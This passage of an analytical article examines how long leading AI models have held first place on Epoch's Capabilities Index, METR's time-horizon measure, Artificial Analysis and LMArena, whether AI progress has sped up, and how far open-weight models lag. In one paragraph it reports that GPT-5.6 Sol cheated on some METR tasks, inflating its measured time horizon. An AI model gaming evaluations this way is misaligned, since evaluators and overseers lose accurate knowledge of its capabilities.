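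Two possible rivals from the spring of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, also lack scores. They are unlikely to have beaten GPT-4, because the companies' later models, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were still more than six points behind it.

### Was GPT-4's lead really the longest?

Epoch AI started the comparison at GPT-4's release because it has few results for earlier models, and newer versions of the index have not solved this problem. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models, but the results still go back only to 2023.

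Epoch AI's provisional scores suggest that no earlier model led for nearly as long, but GPT-3 may have led for about 20 months if only released models count. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Epoch AI's table marks all the larger language models that followed in 2021, such as DeepMind's Gopher and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, as unreleased. OpenAI's improved versions of GPT-3, the InstructGPT models, date from January 2022.

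A smaller model trained with better methods could have overtaken GPT-3 in the meantime, and the table doesn't include every model from that period. Epoch's provisional scores may reflect this. Without published scores, it is safer to call GPT-4's lead the longest since March 2023 than the longest ever.

### How much of the 352 days is certain?

Each row of the table shows how the lead would change if one assumption about the doubtful models were different and the other July scores stayed the same.

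| Assumption | GPT-4's lead (days) | OpenAI's lead (days) |
|---|---|---|
| July scores | 352 | 352 |
| November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo slightly better than GPT-4 | 237 | 352 |
| November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo as good as the April 2024 version | 237 | 464 |
| February 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro as good as the May version | 338 | 338 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra better than GPT-4, counted from its announcement | 267 | 267 |
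| Claude 3 Opus slightly worse than GPT-4 | 392 | 464 |

About 237 days of GPT-4's lead are fairly secure. The remaining 115 depend largely on a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo that could almost as easily have gone the other way. Even 237 days is more than twice as long as any later lead in the July data, and well above the 132 days GPT-5.5 Pro would have if it stayed ahead of Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI's lead is more certain. If GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-4, OpenAI's lead could only have been longer, and the lowest estimate, 267 days, counts Gemini 1.0 Ultra from a date when customers couldn't yet use it. If we count only models that people could use, OpenAI probably led for at least 11 months. That is longer than its 216-day lead in 2025, but the ratio is much smaller than the ratio between GPT-4's lead and those of later individual models.

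## Do seven-week leads mean that AI progress has sped up?

Seven-week leads alone don't show that AI progress has sped up. Leads get shorter when the top score rises faster, but also when companies release smaller improvements more often. Progress on the index probably did speed up in 2024, around when the first reasoning models arrived, and there is weaker evidence that it has sped up again since late 2025. Neither conclusion is based on the length of the leads, which has hardly changed since early 2024.

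### How pace and step size set the length of a lead

The average lead depends on two other numbers:

average lead = average step / pace

The step is the number of points by which a new leader beats the old one, and the pace is the number of points the top score rises in a year. On the July scores, the top score rose 34.4 points in the 784 days from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 16 points a year. That rise took 15 steps, which averaged 2.3 points each. Dividing 2.3 by 16 gives an average lead of 0.14 years, or 52 days.

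Suppose the companies had released twice as many models, each improving on the last by half as much. The average step would be 1.15 points and the average lead 26 days, although AI would be improving no faster than before. If instead the pace had doubled to 32 points a year and the steps had stayed at 2.3 points, the average lead would also be 26 days. Someone who knew only the lengths of the leads couldn't tell which had happened. If the pace and the step size had both doubled, the average lead would still be 52 days.

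GPT-4 led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 1.04 points, so the top score was rising at about 1.1 points a year. Later increases in the top score were more than twice as large, but leads still became much shorter because the score rose about 15 times as fast. If these figures are taken literally, faster progress explains the whole drop in lead length.

But a pace of 1.1 points a year is a poor measure of AI progress at the time, because the period starts just after GPT-4's big jump. In a December 2025 fit that includes some older models, Epoch AI put GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and dated it to March 2022. From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, the pace was about 4 points a year.

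GPT-4's score is also uncertain. If the June 2023 update's lower score is more accurate, Claude 3 Opus was a step of about five points above GPT-4. In that case, the pace tripled afterwards and the average step shrank by more than half. Whether smaller steps contributed to the shorter leads therefore depends on one noisy score.

### Are the jumps faster but smaller?

The Decoder described the recent jumps as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. It is right about the size, since no step after o1's has been as large. Rounded to one decimal place, the 16 steps in the July data were:

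| New leader | Step (points) | New leader | Step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | o3-pro | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.7 | GPT-5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 |
| o1-mini | 6.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3 |
| o1 | 6.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.1 |
| o3 | 2.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.4 |

The two largest steps, o1-mini and o1, began the reasoning-model period, but they are exceptions. The steps have not been shrinking steadily, as the four before o1-mini were all smaller than the average since.

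o1-mini and o1 also had the two longest leads since GPT-4, at 96 and 98 days. That would make sense if rivals need longer to make up six points than one. But there is little sign that larger steps led to longer leads among the other 13 finished leads. The six that began with the largest steps lasted 44 days on average, and the six that began with the smallest lasted 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both made above-average steps for this group, and each lost the lead in about three weeks.

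Whether the "faster" part of The Decoder's description is accurate depends on the period. The table below uses the July scores up to GPT-5.5 Pro. The last row runs from that model's September score to Claude Fable 5.2's November score, and counts Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as the leaders in between.

| Period | Changes of leader | Average step (points) | Pace (points a year) | Average lead (days) |
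|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2024 | 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 37 |
| June to December 2024 | 2 | 6.4 | 26 | 90 |
| December 2024 to October 2025 | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 59 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 5 | 2.2 | 20 | 40 |
| April to November 2026 | 4 | 3.1 | 22 | 50 |

The top score rose fastest in the second half of 2024, when leads were longest. It rose at the same pace in the first and third periods, but leads were more than 50% longer in the third. Since April 2026, jumps have been faster and larger than the average of the previous two years, but the average lead has barely changed.

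These periods are short, so the pace of each depends heavily on the models at either end. GPT-5 Pro, which separates the third period from the fourth, was about two points below the trend that Epoch AI later fitted, which makes the third period look too slow and the fourth too fast. The table is too rough to serve as a history of AI progress, but it is enough to show that short leads and fast progress don't reliably go together.

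### Do companies release models more often?

Seven-week leads do mean that AI progress has sped up, although most of the increase in releases of top models came between 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's September data list each company's scored models by date. Many are small, cheap models that could never have led, so it is more useful to count how often a company beat its own previous best.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
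|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 14 | 9 |

The total more than doubled in 2024, the year leads became short, so more frequent releases probably helped shorten them. It rose by about a quarter in 2025, and the 2026 figure is on course for about the same. The 2023 figures may be a little low because some models from that year have no score.

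The companies' full model ranges have grown faster than this. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI had four scored models in 2023 and 17 in 2025, but only five of those 17 beat all its earlier models. The rest were mostly smaller or cheaper models.

Releases can also come in bursts. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It was the company's first proprietary model above its cheaper Flash line in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Three more Google models had followed by 18 November.

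OpenAI's practice of selling "Pro" and "Codex" (coding) versions of its models only partly explains the short leads. Six of the last eight leaders in the July data are such versions, but only o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro added a change of leader by coming out later than their standard models. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each came out on the same day as the standard model, which would have taken the lead without them.

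If all six variants were removed, other models would take their places and the median lead would fall from 49 days to 42. The variants therefore don't explain the seven-week median, though they do matter for the claim that no later lead reached 100 days.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The direct way to check whether progress has sped up is to look at how fast the top score rose. In the December 2025 analysis by Lee and Edelman, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on the index between December 2021 and late 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet.

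The bent line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio, so progress probably sped up, but how much is uncertain. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also used two standard tests that penalise the extra complexity. The bent line did better than the straight line in 90% of resampled datasets on one test and in about 80% on the other.

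The date is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024 that ends just before o1-mini came out. Reasoning models could still be the cause. If the top score jumped in September 2024, a line that can't jump would have to start climbing earlier.

An error in one data entry may also have moved the date forward. The analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. In the July 2026 table, the May version scores 127.1 and the September version scores 132.7, so the analysis probably combined the September score with the May date. One model out of 17 is unlikely to change the overall result much.

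More frequent releases can make AI progress look faster than it is. The top public score stays flat between releases, even while companies improve their unreleased models. If companies start releasing more often, the public score catches up with those models, which looks like acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by drawing a sloping line from each record to the next, instead of a flat line followed by a jump. It also ran the analysis on only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

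That report compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly.

Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration. For each of the three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact form of the growth is unknown.

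The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Companies can train reasoning models on such tasks automatically, so progress was probably slower on work that is harder to check. The agreement between the three measures is therefore weaker evidence that AI progress has sped up overall than it seems.

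In Epoch AI's September 2026 update of the comparison, the record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. That one-off jump helps explain why the top score rose by 16 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, faster than either line.

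All these comparisons assume that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which is disputed. The case that progress sped up in 2024 is still fairly strong, and much stronger than any case based on how long leads last.

### Has it sped up again since late 2025?

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is one reason to think that AI progress has sped up. Epoch's September trend implied a top score of about 168 for 9 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. In its November newsletter, Epoch AI noted that the score was above the trend but called it "just one data point". That seems right, particularly since Epoch had changed its scoring method a few days before.

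The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline period starts at about the time of the 2024 acceleration, so this would be a further acceleration.

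METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

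Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in its headings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

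The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies. The next table uses the public index as a rough check on both. It compares the pace before and after autumn 2025, with September scores for the older models and October or November scores for the newest.

| | Models compared | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 24 | 1.9 |
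| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), GPT-5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024), Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | 17 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Top score overall | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.2 | 15 | 22 | 1.5 |

The public scores agree surprisingly well with both companies' internal ones. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled, Google's didn't rise, and the ratio for the top score is close to METR's 1.4 for all developers. But each pace is based on only two models, so the match is partly luck. Anthropic's ratio falls to 1.7 if the calculation ends with Claude Fable 5 instead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI's falls to 1.1 if it uses GPT-6 Astra's September score of 166 instead of the October score of 169.

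METR suggested two reasons why Anthropic's ratio was higher than the one for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public scores also suggest a simpler reason: Anthropic went from behind to ahead, so it had to improve faster than the top score did. Its best model was about three points behind OpenAI's in autumn 2025 and five points ahead of the previous record by November 2026.

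The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is more disputed than its size. METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

Training is only one use of computing power, though. Researchers also need it to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this second use reduces AI's share to less than half. The argument uses a simple model of software progress:

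progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, because researchers with more ideas still have to wait for experiments to run. Doubling compute as well doubles the pace. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more compute, and some of the speed-up then comes from the extra compute.

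How much credit AI deserves in that case depends partly on how credit is defined, since the company might not have bought the hardware without AI. Google's public position has also shifted. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, now considers AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

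## Do other rankings show the same turnover?

Other rankings show much the same turnover, as far as it can be counted from published results. The best comparison is METR's time horizon, where the top model changed eight times between February 2025 and April 2026, with a median lead of about 54 days. The top model on the ECI changed nine times in the same period, but the two rankings often had different leaders.

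OpenAI's long lead after March 2023 also appears on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. GPT-4's own lead looks shorter on both LMArena and METR's measure, because OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched or beat it from November 2023.

### METR's time horizon as a ranking

METR's tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may do the work in far less than two hours.

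The table applies Lee's counting rule to these horizons. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's original estimates, which METR (2026) published alongside revised ones. The later figures come from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Company | Released | 50% time horizon | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 56 minutes | 51 |
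| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 94 minutes | 84 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 109 minutes | 29 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 138 minutes | 104 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 November 2025 | 173 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 61 |
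| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | 17.4 hours | unfinished |

Six of these eight changes moved first place from one company to another, compared with four of the nine on the ECI in the same period. METR has no separate entries for OpenAI's Pro models, which account for several of the ECI's changes. Its similar median therefore suggests that the seven-week figure isn't just a result of OpenAI replacing its own models.

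The companies' shares of time in the lead are very different, though. Anthropic led on METR's measure for 129 of the 407 days and never led the ECI in that time. Google led the ECI for 45 days but is missing from METR's sequence. Gemini 3 Pro could add at most a six-day lead, between its release and that of Claude Opus 4.5.

xAI's place on the list is doubtful. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed Grok 4 as the previous record-holder. METR has since raised o3's horizon to 121 minutes, using a larger set of tasks, without re-estimating Grok 4. If Grok 4 never led, the median lead is 56 days. Leaving out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, gives 51.

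Each horizon is highly uncertain. METR's original intervals were 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4. Some of this error affects all the models together, as on the ECI. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would change how impressive the models look much more than their order.

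### What happens when a ranking skips models?

A model can't take the lead on METR's measure until METR has tested it, and a test usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating the results as a complete record of the most capable models.

The delay in publishing results can hide most of a short lead. METR published GPT-5.2's result on 4 February 2026, the day before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 led for 56 days by release date, but METR's page showed an older leader for the first 55. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Opus 4.5 as the model with the longest measured horizon in mid-January, more than a month after GPT-5.2 came out.

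Sparse testing can also make a lead look much longer than it was. METR added no models to its page between 8 May and at least 6 October 2026, while the ECI's top model changed three times. Mythos Preview therefore stayed first on METR's page all summer without being compared with GPT-5.5 or most other new models.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Sol was behind Mythos Preview on the first figure and far ahead on the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

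The test also had too few long tasks to compare the strongest models, since only five of the 228 take a human 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November, after METR had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was among the models that could finish tasks of about a working week. Mythos Preview's lead had therefore probably ended, but the date depends on which models METR tested.

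### Did GPT-4 lead for a year elsewhere?

On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 8.5 minutes. By that measure, GPT-4's lead lasted at most 237 days. On the larger set of tasks, their horizons fell to 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, which is effectively a tie, as in the ECI's September scores.

METR's measure doesn't separate models with such short horizons well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a horizon in that range considerably, so even the larger gap in METR's original results is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was better.

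Versions of GPT-4 ranked first on LMArena's main chat ranking from May 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed them in late March 2024. OpenAI held the lead throughout that period, but the original GPT-4 held it for only part of the time because voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo.

A more recent version of the ECI adds to the doubt. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, lists GPT-4's score as 122 in November 2026, nearly four points below its July score. The lower score would make it more likely that GPT-4 Turbo overtook GPT-4, unless the new version also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score.

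METR's tally is a rough check for the years after that. METR re-estimated 14 models in January 2026, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and counted 11 as state of the art when they came out. That implies ten changes of leader by November 2025, compared with 12 on the ECI.

### Artificial Analysis and its changing tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Version 5, from October 2026, has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model.

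Fixed weights should make the order more stable between versions. Adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones, so two close models can't swap places the way Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro did when the ECI was refit. One of the nine tests produces chess-style ratings, which would normally shift as new models join, but Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

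A new version, however, can change all the scores at once. Artificial Analysis used nine versions in 2026, and by October it had dropped, updated or replaced every test in January's version. Some changes had little effect. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade answers, most scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top. But other changes made scores from different versions impossible to compare. In January, the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, because the new tests were harder.

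Version 5 also changed the gaps between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was three points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. If a change of tests can add nine points to a gap, it can easily reverse the order of two models that are one point apart. A count of leaders across versions would therefore include changes caused by new tests as well as those caused by better models.

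The index has no complete sequence back to 2023 on its current scale. It began in January 2024, when most of GPT-4's lead was already over. Globaia used it to chart the competition between labs until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because the index's version 5 had re-scored only the newest models.

Results from autumn 2026 show rapid turnover. Before version 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53, according to the marketing company Improvado. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, one point ahead of Astra. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first.

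That makes at least two changes in about ten weeks, although new tests may have caused the first. On the ECI, the lead changed only once in the same period after Astra took it, because Epoch gave Opus 5.5 and Astra the same score. Opus 5.5 counts as a leader in one ranking but not the other because of a single point.

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on the same day as version 5 to track capability on one continuous scale. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory, so it can link old tests to new ones. It shows only the highest-scoring effort setting for each model, so different settings of the same model can't add changes of leader. The Progress Index is a better basis for counting leads than the Intelligence Index, but so far Artificial Analysis has used it to chart progress and the gaps between groups of models, and has not published a count of leads.

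### Votes on LMArena

LMArena shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks them to vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a larger gap between two models means the higher-rated one should win more often. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, so a clear, friendly answer can beat a more accurate one.

Voting noise makes it hard to tell which of two closely rated models is better. On the Elo scale used in chess, a model with a five-point advantage should win about 50.7% of its direct comparisons with the other model. It would take roughly 19,000 head-to-head votes for that advantage to be twice the standard error. LMArena reduces the noise by also using votes against other models, but a new model starts with few votes of either kind.

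First place can therefore change without a release as more votes come in. This should produce more changes of leader than Lee's method, which applies one set of scores to the whole period. Counting only leads larger than the margin of error would remove many of these changes, but it would leave long stretches without a clear leader. In autumn 2026, for example, Fable 5.1 was first on LMArena's ranking for AI agents, but Improvado noted that Fable's error bars overlapped with Astra's.

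### Which model leads at what?

Which model leads can depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of ranking, as Epoch AI's own scores for mathematics and software engineering show. On 16 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index, Lee reported that Astra had also set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, however, Astra scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1.

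These scores use the same scale as the general index, so Astra's 170 means it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170. The subject scores use fewer benchmarks than the general score, so a gap of two or three points is less certain. But Fable 5.1 also beat Astra in another software ranking, Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, where Astra scored 67, according to the news site OODA Loop.

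First place is even more divided on individual tests. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests.

| Test | Kind of task | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with credit for avoiding false answers | Claude Opus 5.5 |
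| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks using text commands | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | Meta's Muse Wonder Full |

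Meta and Moonshot have never led the ECI, but each had the best model on one of these tests. Even the leading country can depend on the ranking. Epoch AI points out that every ECI leader since 2023 has been American. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that US and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*.

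Any overall ranking depends on how much each kind of task counts. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by four percentage points on FrontierCode, and Astra beat Opus 5.5 by 11 on the physics test. If Artificial Analysis moved ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to the physics test, Astra would gain 1.5 points on Opus 5.5. That would probably be enough to put Astra first, even though neither model had changed.

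## How far behind the leader are its rivals, and what do unreleased models change?

A lead ends as soon as any company releases a better model, but most developers need much longer than seven weeks to match the leader. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, and in early 2026 open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones. These figures leave out models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it would probably have taken first place in April 2026 if the index had included it.

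### Short leads, long lags

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, another model had first beaten its score only 29 days earlier. xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta on 17 April 2026, and it scored 148.94 points in Epoch AI's July table. GPT-5 had beaten that score on 7 August 2025, which put Grok 4.3 Beta 253 days behind. By then, five more models had led the index after GPT-5.

Leads and lags don't have to change together. If the leading companies overtook each other every seven weeks, and a slower company reached each score seven months later, the slower company would always be about four leaders behind despite the short leads.

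### How large are the lags?

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI. The last two come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), who used scores from Artificial Analysis.

| Models that lag | Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, behind US | ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight, behind closed | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
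| Open-weight, behind closed | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Open-weight, behind closed | Furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | Artificial Analysis | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

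Epoch AI measured the Chinese lag by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last date when the leading US model was no better. It counted scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, so GPT-4's long lead also raises the seven-month average.

The same rule gives a shorter lag for spring 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.19 in the July table, within a point of Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba released it on 19 May, 159 days after GPT-5.2 Pro raised the top score to more than a point above Qwen's. Without the one-point allowance, the lag would be 182 days.

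Nearly all the leading Chinese models in that analysis were open-weight, yet Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of only three months over roughly the same years. Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose open-weight Llama 3.1-405B came within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after that model's release. Chinese models were never less than four months behind.

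The measured lag also depends on how "catching up" is defined. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI refitted the index many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This is generous, because the older model could be ahead in the other 95%. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

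The gap in points fits the longer estimate better. Open models were eight points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The top score has risen by 16 points a year since Claude 3 Opus, and at that rate an eight-point gap takes six months to close.

Lags also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags longer than the four-month headline figure for cybersecurity and for a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. The cybersecurity score draws on many benchmarks that are not in the general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap changed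 again by October.

Raschka's figures describe a single day, not an average. Counting back 177 days from 3 December gives 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and 93 days gives 1 September, about when Fable 5.1 came out. The lags seem to run from the release of a particular closed model to the day of the comparison. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind when Moonshot first offered it to customers on 23 October. The group's lag also grows by a day every day until a better model joins the group, because each model's lag keeps growing after its release.

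The gap in points varies in the same way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, well below the average of eight from earlier in the year. Mozilla also estimated from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which would mean closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

### Why benchmark tuning can make gaps look smaller

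All these estimates convert a benchmark score into a date, so anything that inflates the score shortens the estimated lag. The effect can be large because the top score rises in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.41 in the July table, and it was 153 days behind when it was released in April 2026. If tuning had inflated that score by two points, the model's true score would be below GPT-5's and its true lag would be 256 days.

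Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more than closed developers do. One way to check this is to compare results on public benchmarks with those on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

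That is a big difference, equal to about five ECI points at the usual pace. Tuning is a plausible cause, but the comparison uses only about 110 results, and the private benchmarks may simply test skills at which open models are weaker.

On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had scored it above GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi fell much further behind when Artificial Analysis later changed its tests. Moonshot may have tuned the model for the old tests, or the new ones may have covered more of what Kimi does badly.

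### If o3 had counted from its announcement

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three days after it released the scored version of o1. Lee counts o3 only from its public release, 117 days after the announcement.

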